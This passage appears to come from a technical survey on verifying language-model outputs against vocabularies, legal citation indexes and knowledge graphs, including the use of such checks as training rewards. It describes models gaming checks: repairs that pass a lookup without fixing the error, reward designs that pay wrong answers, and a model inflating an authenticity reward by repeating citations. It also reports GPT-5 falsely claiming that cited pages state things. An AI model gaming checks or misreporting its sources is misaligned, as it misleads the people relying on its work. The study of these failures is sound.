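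### Matching ontologies with language models

People cannot compare every concept in two large vocabularies by hand, so researchers have developed ontology matching programs, which find corresponding concepts automatically. Older programs rely mainly on names, synonyms and the structure of the hierarchy, so they have trouble with unlisted wordings, just as a linker that matches spellings does.

*GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026) uses a language model to add text that can be compared when matching concepts between two ontologies. GenOM first collects each concept's names, parents and formal definition, and the language model uses them to write a description. An embedding model then retrieves the concepts in the other ontology with the most similar descriptions, and a language model judges whether each pair is equivalent. Finally, GenOM combines these judgements with the similarity scores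 and exact name matches, and keeps only the high-confidence matches.

The researchers tested GenOM on five biomedical matching tasks with ontologies that included SNOMED CT and the Disease Ontology. They report that it often performed competitively and surpassed many earlier systems, both traditional and based on language models. Further tests, in which they removed parts of the program, confirmed that the generated descriptions helped.

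However, GenOM searches only for equivalent concepts, while many entries in a practical map link a concept to a broader or narrower one. Language models have been weak at making this distinction. Song and colleagues describe an earlier GPT-4o system that found a large share of the right matches but had trouble separating equivalent concepts from a concept and its parent. A checker that treats such a pair as equivalent repeats the BMI error above.

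The generated descriptions can also lose details. One SNOMED CT concept in the paper is a product containing "only" betamethasone and calcipotriol, two skin drugs. The formal definition given there requires both ingredients but does not exclude a third, and neither does the English sentence that software produces from it. The word "only" appears in the concept's name, which the language model also receives, so the description is right only if the model uses the name.

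Korchmar, Huser and colleagues, in *Automating data standardization through ad hoc SNOMED modeling with LLM*, restrict the model more tightly. Their program builds a formal definition step by step instead of prompting the model for a matching concept, and at each step the model may choose only from the options that SNOMED CT's rules allow. A reasoner then places the finished definition in the hierarchy, so the program can return a broader concept when there is no equivalent. For "Pyogenic abscess of liver", it returned "Pyogenic hepatic abscess" and "Bacterial liver abscess" as broader concepts. The first is another wording of the original term, so the program found the right concept but labelled it as broader when it was equivalent.

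The pilot used 45 terms that an expert had classed as simple, and a single expert judged the results. That is enough to show that the method can work, but not to estimate its error rate on ordinary medical records. A wrong choice from the permitted options, such as the wrong body part, would also go unnoticed, because the definition would still follow the rules.

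## Checking legal citations

Unlike a MedDRA code, a legal citation has parts that each state a fact, so software can check them against one another. American lawyers follow a standard format called the Bluebook. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, explain it with this example:

> Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

| Part | In the example | What it states |
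|---|---|---|
| Case name | Aves v. Shah | The parties |
| Reporter citation | 997 F.2d 762 | The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series |
| Pincite | 767 | The page that supports the lawyer's point |
| Court and year | 10th Cir. 1993 | The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993 |

A reporter is a series of volumes that collects court decisions. If a higher court later reversed a decision, a lawyer citing it notes the reversal at the end of the citation.

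### What an index can settle

Some invented citations can be identified without a search. The *Federal Reporter*'s second series ended with volume 999, so a citation to "1204 F.2d 15" must be wrong. Software checks other citations by looking up the volume and page in an index of decisions. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, offers this lookup. It compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

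As in a label check, the software compares the case name returned by the lookup with the name in the document. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the decision that begins on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The software has to allow for abbreviations because lawyers shorten case names in many ways. It can also compare the court and year.

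To check a page number or a quotation, the software needs the text of the decision, divided into the reporter's pages. It can then confirm that page 767 belongs to *Aves v. Shah* and contains the quoted words. An exact search wrongly flags quotations that a lawyer has legitimately altered, for instance by putting a changed word in square brackets.

A real decision may no longer be good law. *Roe v. Wade*, 410 U.S. 113 (1973), would pass all these checks, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. Finding this out requires a citator, an index of how later decisions have treated each case. The best known are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw, both of which are paid research services.

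A statute citation points to a place in a code, which arranges a legislature's laws by subject. In "15 U.S.C. § 1692a(6)(F)(iii)", 15 is a title, or subject division, of the United States Code, and 1692a is a section. The parts in brackets identify one clause in the definition of "debt collector". Software can check a citation level by level and report where a false one fails. Because the structure is regular, statute checks can also be used as a training reward.

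As with billing codes, whether a legal provision is in force depends on the date. Legislatures amend and repeal sections, so a checker needs the version that applied to the events in the case, which may not be the latest one. A checker that searches only the U.S. Code can also accept a provision that a court has struck down. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down the formula in 52 U.S.C. § 10303(b) that decided which places needed federal approval to change their voting rules, but the Code still contains it.

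None of these steps shows that an authority supports the argument. *Brown v. Board of Education* is real and still good law, but it wouldn't support an argument about a late delivery. Hicks says that catching a misstated case takes "a careful read" of it.

An index can also include false entries. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge attached one of the fake cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to the decision as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both initially added the full text of "Varghese", with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days. At least two real decisions now mention "Varghese", so a program that treats any mention in a court opinion as proof that a case exists would accept it.

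### How often models invent citations

Liu and colleagues tested eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They collected filings in which courts had found AI-generated errors and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt was a request for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay court fees she says she cannot afford. Each model answered the same 92 prompts.

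The answers contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, and the difference from GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

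A document with more citations is more likely to contain a hallucinated one. The answers averaged about 11 citations each. If errors were independent, an answer with 11 citations would contain at least one hallucinated citation 13% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 53% of the time at GPT-5.1's.

The cause of the rise is unclear. Newer models write more citations per document and cite less famous cases, which models might be more likely to get wrong. But GPT-4o cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rate, so obscurity alone cannot explain GPT-5.1's result. The prompts also came from filings that had gone wrong, and may be harder than ordinary legal work. But the count leaves out real cases cited for claims they do not support, so the full error rate must be higher. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1.

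### A benchmark with five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, to test whether AI systems can find such errors. They took 1,000 of the texts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers were likely to have used language models, and planted errors in half of them.

| Error type | How the researchers made it | Errors in the full set |
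|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Cited a reporter that does not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 158 |
| Case name mismatch | Swapped in the name or number of another real case | 189 |
| Incorrect pincite | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same case | 177 |
| Verbatim misquote | Replaced one or two quoted words with synonyms | 167 |
| Content misrepresentation | Changed what the case supposedly decided | 416 |

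The other 300 texts, which supplied most of the misrepresentations, are language models' statements of what a case decided. They come from *Large Legal Fictions*, a 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues. The Princeton researchers checked each one in Westlaw and judged only 42 correct.

The planted errors differ from natural ones. A list of real reporters is enough to catch the planted "Cal. Rptr. 4th", but a model usually invents a case in a reporter that exists. The planted misquotes are probably harder to catch than many real ones, because a single changed word is harder to notice than a sentence the model invented.

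The researchers gave five models tools to look up citations in CourtListener, search the text of a decision and search the web. Each model had up to 30 steps per text and recorded each citation, quotation and statement about a case as correct, hallucinated or pending. For comparison, the researchers ran the same models without tools. They also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.8 and similar tools, but it organised the work in its own way. The table gives results on the 390 texts reserved for testing.

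| System | Precision, with tools | Recall, with tools | F1, with tools | Precision, no tools | Recall, no tools | F1, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 45.9% | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
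| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 25.3% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 14.6% | 35.1% | 20.7% |

Tools raised every model's recall, but they also led Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B to flag so many more correct passages that their F1-scores fell. GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged contained no error. Claude Code missed more errors than GPT-5, but about three quarters of its flags were right.

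Precision would be lower on most real filings because errors are more common in the benchmark, where about a quarter of citations contain one (1,107 of 4,499). If 50 of 1,000 citations were wrong, and each system kept the same recall and raised as many false alarms per correct citation as in the benchmark, GPT-5 would find 42 errors and raise about 380 false alarms. Claude Code would find 31 and raise about 61. These estimates are rough because a false alarm can also concern a quotation or a statement about a case.

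The next table shows recall by error type for the five models that used the researchers' own setup.

| Error type | GPT-5 | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.9% | 58.1% |
| Case name mismatch | 100.0% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 84.2% | 49.1% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 50.9% | 18.9% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
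| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 64.3% | 78.6% | 42.9% | 31.0% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 48.9% | 60.3% | 51.1% | 45.8% |

The better models easily caught the errors that a lookup can confirm. Claude Code caught 93.5% of the non-existent citations and 83.8% of the mismatched names, but only 66.4% of the misrepresentations. Going by the figures, wrong page numbers made up about half of the errors GPT-5 missed.

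Some of GPT-5's misses had little to do with law. In 36.7% of the misses, it ran out of steps before reaching the error, often after repeating a search that had already failed. In another 30.6%, it behaved unreliably, for example by stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format. These problems would probably be worse on whole documents, since the test texts had a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

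GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659" and "Plyer v. Doe" for "Plyler v. Doe". A mismatch therefore does not prove that someone used AI.

### Missing cases and missing page numbers

A free database may hold a decision without the page numbers that lawyers cite. Those numbers come from commercial publishers' printed volumes, and for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis supply them. Of the decisions that the systems retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Without page numbers, a checker can still search any available text for a quotation, but it cannot confirm the cited page and should abstain on it.

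CourtListener is also missing whole cases. The researchers extracted 27,949 different citations from the original briefs, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them (about 10%). Most of these were Westlaw or Lexis citations, such as "2019 WL 1396975", which use a company's own numbering. If 50 of 1,000 citations were invented, a checker that treated every unmatched citation as fake would flag those 50 and about 97 real ones.

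Some models made this closed-world mistake. The test texts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the rest through other sources, including court dockets and opinions that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided.

### The right case but the wrong page

Missing data does not fully explain why models overlook wrong page numbers. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave the model a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, and asked it whether the page supported the statement.

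Verma took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs and altered them in controlled ways. Easy alterations replaced the case with one from an unrelated document. Medium alterations, possible only for the court opinions, replaced it with another case cited nearby. Hard alterations kept the case and changed only the page. The test covered 14 configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, five of which appear below.

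| Model | Unrelated case caught, opinions | Wrong page caught, opinions | Correct citations flagged, opinions | Wrong page caught, briefs | Correct citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
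| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

All 14 configurations caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases. They caught 74% to 93% of the other cases from the same document. No model caught more than 61% of the wrong pages in the court opinions, and GPT-4o reached that figure only by also flagging a third of the correct citations.

One example concerns the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which courts must read a company's statements in context. The citation gave page 364 of a decision about a Trump casino, and Verma changed it to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and justified this with a sentence about context that is not on the page. In about two thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation likewise described the page as "expressly" or "explicitly" stating something it did not, which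 would reassure a lawyer who read only the explanation.

Verma concludes that the models accept a page because it covers the same topic as the statement. A wrong page in the same case usually discusses the same dispute and law, so it looks relevant even when it does not support the statement.

A simple text search could have caught many of these errors. Most of the hard examples included a quotation, and in 92% of the quoted examples that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page. The search would also flag some properly altered quotations, but it makes sense to run it first and use a model only for the remaining citations.

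Verma tried a stricter prompt instead, telling the models to look for quoted words and to judge support from the cited page alone. This raised recall on wrong pages in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but the models also flagged more correct citations. Verma thinks the models became more likely to flag citations overall without becoming more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarm rate on opinions rose from 11.9% to 36.4%. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because that model's recall rose from 36.5% to 51.5% while its false alarm rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

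The recall figures may be slightly too low, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the same point. Three legal analysts reviewed 23 citations from each dataset and agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Citing the wrong page is also a less serious error than citing a case that does not support the argument at all. The test is useful mainly as a controlled way to see whether a model checks that the cited text supports the argument, and its results suggest that models often fail to do this.

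A lawyer can make an unsupported statement harder for a program to detect by removing its quotation marks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who did this to fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place. A search for quoted words would have flagged the original brief but missed the false statements in the revised one.

### Counting court decisions about invented citations

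Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. His *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 decisions in May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 in November. The count includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

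The count is of decisions rather than citations, so *Mata v. Avianca* is one entry, although it records ten fabricated cases, a false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The count leaves out every error that nobody noticed or that a court did not mention in a decision. It probably over-represents fabricated cases, because these are the easiest for an opponent or a judge to expose, so it cannot show how common unsupported citations are compared with fabricated ones.

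Other lists give different totals because they use different rules and sources. In early June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 American decisions. UNC Law Library found 889 with a warning notice on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones.

Reports differ on whether filings with fabricated citations are increasing. Liu and colleagues write that the number is growing steadily, but their graph shows a cumulative total, which cannot fall. Robert reports that Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

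Late additions make the decline less certain. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way. Courts also rule some time after a party files, so a fall in decisions reflects filings from months earlier.

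Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so we can't calculate a rate. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That may be true as a share of all litigation, but the count isn't enough to show it. The burden on the courts is easier to document. Bloomberg Government describes a Texas judge who found that the only real case cited in a brief was one the opposing lawyer had supplied. The judge complained that the court had few resources to spare for finding such errors.

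### Who can afford to check

People without lawyers account for about 60% of the American decisions in Charlotin's database, according to UNC Law Library. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison (2025), is not surprised that they use free or cheap AI tools in a country where most people cannot afford a lawyer. People without lawyers are also the least likely to have Westlaw or Lexis. Liu and colleagues cite charges of up to $100 a query, and PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges by the page. Lawyers can have limited access too. Those in *Mata* said their limited research subscription had made it hard to find federal cases.

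CourtListener lets anyone check whether a case exists without a subscription. Its web page looks up one citation at a time, and a separate service for developers can check a whole brief. CourtListener does not yet show whether a case is still good law. Hicks says that Free Law Project is building a free citator to do this and testing it on examples labelled with the help of more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Until it is ready, people without a subscription may have no systematic way to learn that a lesser-known decision is no longer good law.

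Canada shows that the gap can be avoided. The nonprofit CanLII provides free judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that said checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American court could not assume that the check is so simple. Even so, the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately.

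Better access would help programs as well as people. It would prevent many false alarms about real cases and let programs check more page numbers. Verma's results suggest that it would help less with checking whether a case supports the claim it is cited for, since the models in that test were already given the page.

### How law compares with medical coding

Case citations form a closed set, like billing codes, so a checker can look up whether a court decision begins on page 762 of volume 997. For both citations and billing codes, the name provides a second check on the number, and the date determines which version applies. But one decision may have several citations from different publishers, and the checker needs to recognize that they refer to the same case.

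Legal citations differ from drug names mainly in what a checker can do after the lookup. Once it has identified a drug as naproxen, it can often consult a label or a knowledge graph that lists the drug's uses and side effects. No list records every argument that a court decision supports. The closest is Westlaw's index, in which editors summarize the points of law in each case and sort them by topic. The index can show that a case discusses a subject, but the case may still undercut the argument of the lawyer who cites it.

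Whether a case supports a statement also depends on judgement, unlike the meaning of a code. Lawyers often argue by analogy, claiming that a decision about one set of facts should govern another, and opposing lawyers may draw different conclusions from the same case. Verma's test avoids this difficulty because it covers only whether a page supports a statement, yes or no, and leaves out whether the court's decision is binding and how closely the facts match. A checker can report firmly that a citation is fake or misnamed, but for support, the most dependable thing it can do is show the cited page beside the sentence and let someone who knows the case decide.

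## Using the checks during generation and training

Developers can use checks to influence how a model writes, as well as to grade finished documents. The four main ways, from the weakest influence on the model to the strongest, are sending failures to a person, returning them to the model for another attempt, preventing the model from writing unlisted terms, and rewarding the model in training for passing.

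### Sending failures to a person

The software runs the check on the finished text and holds back whatever fails. A reviewer then sees the flagged item beside the vocabulary entry or source passage, and corrects or approves it. MEDIC, for example, leaves the medication directions it blocks to a technician. Amazon Pharmacy recorded a third fewer near-misses after adopting MEDIC.

The benefit depends on both the check and the reviewer. If the check flags 90% of the errors and the reviewer corrects 90% of those, together they remove 81% of the errors. Too many false alarms may lower the share the reviewer corrects, because a reviewer who rarely finds a real error may start approving flagged items out of habit.

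A reviewer who sees only flagged outputs will miss errors that pass the check. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to add plausible but unnecessary diagnosis codes. For example, a model may code a patient's difficulty walking as well as the displaced spinal disc that explains it. Both codes are valid, so a lookup flags neither. The researchers prefer extra codes to missing ones because a human coder can more easily delete an extra code than notice a missing one. But the coder has to read every code to do this, not just the flagged ones.

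### Returning the error for another attempt

A retry loop has four steps.

1. The model writes a term and its code.
2. The software checks them. If they fail, it gives the model the error message, which a program such as linkml-term-validator can supply.
3. The model tries again.
4. After a fixed number of failures, the software sends the case to a person.

The typical failure is a repair that satisfies the check without correcting the mistake. Suppose a patient took naproxen and the model writes "RxNorm 141962, naproxen 250 mg tablet". The software reports that 141962 is the code for azithromycin 250 mg capsules. The model can remove the mismatch by changing the code to 198013, which is right, or by changing the drug to azithromycin, which is wrong. Both versions pass the check, so to prevent the second repair, the software has to compare the drug with the source document again after every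 attempt.

Two studies measured the benefit of a second attempt, although neither used a failed lookup to trigger it. Adeseye and Isoaho (2026), in *An Ontology-Guided Verification Pipeline for Accurate Medical Specialist Classification Using LLMs*, had models match 4,999 medical records to the right kind of specialist. The program asked each question three times in slightly different words and had the model compare the answers if they disagreed. This raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 92.9% to 93.9%, and of a heavily compressed version from 71.2% to 80.2%. The program used the same medical ontology with and without repetition, so the gains came from the repetition rather than the ontology.

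Yuan and colleagues tested a method for rechecking generated diagnosis codes. Two experts coded each of 207 outpatient notes, a further review settled disagreements, and the researchers kept 120 notes for testing. A model first wrote ICD-10-CM codes for each note. For each code, the software then listed its neighbours, meaning codes with the same parent or grandparent in the hierarchy and codes connected to it in the official index. A language model then read the note and chose the best description from the list. The table gives F1-scores, and its last column shows the score that perfect choices from the same lists would have achieved.

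| Model | First attempt | After the second look | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |

The paper reports that the method improved Claude 3 Haiku by up to 16 points, of which 15.3 came from fine-tuning on 67 notes and 0.7 from the second look. Without fine-tuning, the second look added 5.6 points, but it added none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, and a newer one might choose better.

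A rough calculation suggests why better first attempts gain less from a second look. Suppose a model gets 56 of 100 codes right, and the right code is among the neighbours for another 11. If the model then chooses correctly in 82% of those 67 cases, it ends with about 55 right codes. The second look corrects some mistakes but replaces about as many right codes with wrong ones.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of each outcome. In one note, the model had coded pain in the right knee although the patient's left knee hurt, and the second look corrected the code. In another, the model's first code was R78.71, an abnormal level of lead in the blood, but the correct code was R79.9, an unspecified abnormality of blood chemistry. The second look changed R78.71 to R78.9, which is valid but still wrong.

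### Restricting the model to listed terms

Software can also prevent a language model from generating invalid codes. The model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. Restricted generation removes the pieces that cannot lead to an entry on the list, and the model selects from the rest, so every finished code is on the list.

This guarantees a valid code but not the right one. Suppose the list has only two RxNorm codes, 198013 for the naproxen tablet and 141962 for azithromycin, and the model writes one digit at a time. The patient took naproxen. Both codes begin with 1, and the model assigns these probabilities to the second digit:

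| Second digit | Model's probability | After restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (no such code on the list) | 60% | removed |
| 4 (azithromycin) | 25% | 62.5% |
| 9 (naproxen) | 15% | 37.5% |

The software removes the 7, and the model picks the most likely remaining digit, 4. Only one code begins with 14, so the software forces the other digits and the output is 141962. Without the restriction, the model would have written an invented code, which a lookup would have caught. A lookup won't catch 141962 because it is a valid code, even though it is the wrong one.

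Choosing the right code from a list is a separate skill. Yuan and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet lists of neighbouring codes that always included the right one. When the lists included all kinds of neighbour, the model chose correctly 82.2% of the time from descriptions alone and 77.3% of the time from codes and descriptions together.

PLM-ICD, the last program in the table above, also cannot invent a code, because it is a classifier that scores every code on a fixed list and returns those above a threshold. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, tested it on hospital discharge summaries with ICD-9 codes. Its precision was 61.0%, so 39% of the codes it assigned were not among those in the hospital's records. The dataset leaves out codes with fewer than ten training examples, and neither a fixed-list classifier nor a restricted language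 model can assign a code that is not on its list. A developer should therefore add a "none" option to the list, as SNO-PI does.

### Memorising codes and looking them up

A developer could instead try to teach a model the codes by fine-tuning it on the vocabulary. In *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) measured how well this works. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which covers signs and symptoms, and 802 terms from the Gene Ontology (GO). The training data presented each chosen term with its code in five differently worded questions, and training repeated the whole set 20 times.

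| Terms | Correct codes before training | Correct codes after training |
|---|---|---|
| HPO, used in training | 1.1% | 71.9% |
| GO, used in training | about 5% | 61.8% |
| GO, left out of training | about 6% | 11.2% |

The model still got more than a quarter of the HPO codes wrong after studying them for 20 rounds. It was fastest to learn the codes it had produced at least once in 50 random attempts before training. Studying some codes rarely helped it with others. Training corrected its answers for 22 (5.8%) of the 378 GO codes that it had initially got wrong and did not study.

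Training also damaged existing knowledge. Of the 44 GO codes the model knew beforehand, it got 24 wrong at some point during training, mostly ones outside the training set. The test may even overstate how well the model memorises terms, because the researchers excluded terms that never appear in the curated records linking terms to diseases or genes. The excluded terms make up about 40% of the HPO and 54% of the GO.

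A lookup can return any code in the release, and replacing one file updates them all, so it makes sense for the model to name the concept and for software to supply the code. But the software has to accept different wordings of the same concept. In Yuan and colleagues' study, when Claude 3 Haiku wrote only descriptions, its F1-score was 11.0 even after fine-tuning, perhaps because its wording seldom matched an official label exactly.

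### Medical codes and knowledge graphs as rewards

The strongest use of a check is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the adjustment for each answer depends on its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

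A vocabulary check is attractive as a reward because it can score thousands of answers without human graders. Only differences within a group of answers matter, so the model learns whatever distinguishes the answers that pass from those that fail.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train small models to assign diagnosis and procedure codes. The reward was the F1-score of the model's codes against those in the hospital's records, not just whether the codes were valid. The table shows Qwen3-4B's F1-scores, pooled over all codes, on two sets of discharge summaries.

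| Method | ICD-9 records | ICD-10 records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, best prompt without training | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised training | 45.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised training and rewards | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| PLM-ICD | 59.7 | 59.6 |

Supervised training, in which the model imitates correct answers, brought most of the improvement. The reward added 7 to 11 points but did not always help with rare codes. After the reward stage, a smaller model's pooled score on the ICD-10 records rose from 49.5 to 53.3, while its average over codes, which counts rare and common codes equally, fell from 11.8 to 10.8.

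The scoring program removes invalid codes before it calculates the reward, so an invented code doesn't lower the reward if the answer also contains valid ones. The program also merges duplicates, so repeating a correct code doesn't increase the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier model in this field that was trained with rewards, DRG-Sapphire, which assigns the codes hospitals use to group stays for payment.

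In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) generated multiple-choice medical questions from paths in a knowledge graph based on the UMLS. They trained Qwen3 14B on 19,660 questions with worked answers, then trained it further with rewards on another 5,000. The model answered 83.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 76.0% for a version given only supervised training on all 24,660.

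Their reward has two parts. The model receives 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It also receives up to 1.5 for mentioning the concepts on the path:

path reward = 1.2 × share of the path's words mentioned + 0.3 if it mentions at least two

A penalty for repetition then reduces the path reward. The program checks only the words in the concepts' names, not the relations between them. For the path "naproxen, causes, stomach ulcer", a model that reasons that naproxen treats stomach ulcers would still get the full path reward of 1.5. Under these settings, a wrong answer that mentions every concept on the path scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a right answer that mentions none scores 0.1.

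*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a reward that avoids this. The model receives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and only a right answer can earn the path reward, which is capped at 0.8. *MedCEG* (2025) includes a measure based on whole triplets. It is the share of reference triplets that the model's reasoning covers.

*Lung-R1* (2026), which concerns lung diseases, assigns half of the reward to the diagnosis, a quarter to whether the graph supports the claims in the reasoning, and a quarter to whether the relations are consistent with it. A true claim that is missing from the graph lowers the reward, so training can discourage correct statements.

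### A reward for authentic statutes

The most detailed study of such a reward comes from law. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about Chinese court cases. In the first stage, they used supervised training on 2.7 million questions with reasoning and answers. Reasoning is usually much longer than the answer and would otherwise dominate the training, so they gave the two equal weight.

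In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning with a main reward for correct results and six extra signals. These covered the output's layout, its data format, the format of statute citations, the writing style, the authenticity of the cited statutes, and whether the statutes support the conclusion. The program calculates the authenticity signal in four steps:

1. It extracts each citation from the model's reasoning, with the statute's name, number and quoted content.
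2. It uses embeddings to find the real statute whose text is most similar to the quoted content.
3. It accepts the citation if that statute contains the quoted content word for word, the number is the same, and the name is an accepted one.
4. It divides the number of accepted citations by the total number. An answer without citations scores 0.

Only one extra signal is active at a time. After every 100 training steps, the program tests the model on a separate set of development cases. If the best score has improved by less than 0.0005 over the last four tests, the program restores the best version of the model from that period and replaces the signal with the next one.

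Hu and colleagues tested the method on ChJGBench, a set of 3,462 real criminal, civil and administrative cases. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6406 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.6735 |
| Standard supervised training | 0.7399 |
| Standard supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 0.7687 |
| Balanced supervised training | 0.7667 |
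| Balanced, then main reward only | 0.7684 |
| Balanced, then all signals at once | 0.7671 |
| Balanced, then signals in turn, without restoring the best version | 0.7718 |
| Balanced, then the full method | 0.7786 |

Balanced supervised training raised the score from 0.6406 to 0.7667, about 91% of the total improvement. Reinforcement learning that used all the signals one after another then raised it to 0.7786. Using all the signals at once was no better than using the main reward alone, so the schedule seems to matter more than the number of signals. Differences of a few thousandths may be due to chance, since changing only the order of the signals in a separate test moved the score by up to 0.0064.

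Hu and colleagues report no run that left out only the authenticity signal, so their experiments do not show how much it contributed. The development score rose at first while the signal was active and then levelled off, but the main reward was active too.

### Raising the reward by repeating citations

Hu and colleagues also compared keeping the authenticity signal on throughout training with dropping it when progress stopped. In both cases, they started from the model with balanced supervised training and used authenticity as the only extra signal.

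| Training | Score for applying the right statutes | Authenticity reward | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| Signal always on | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| Signal dropped | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

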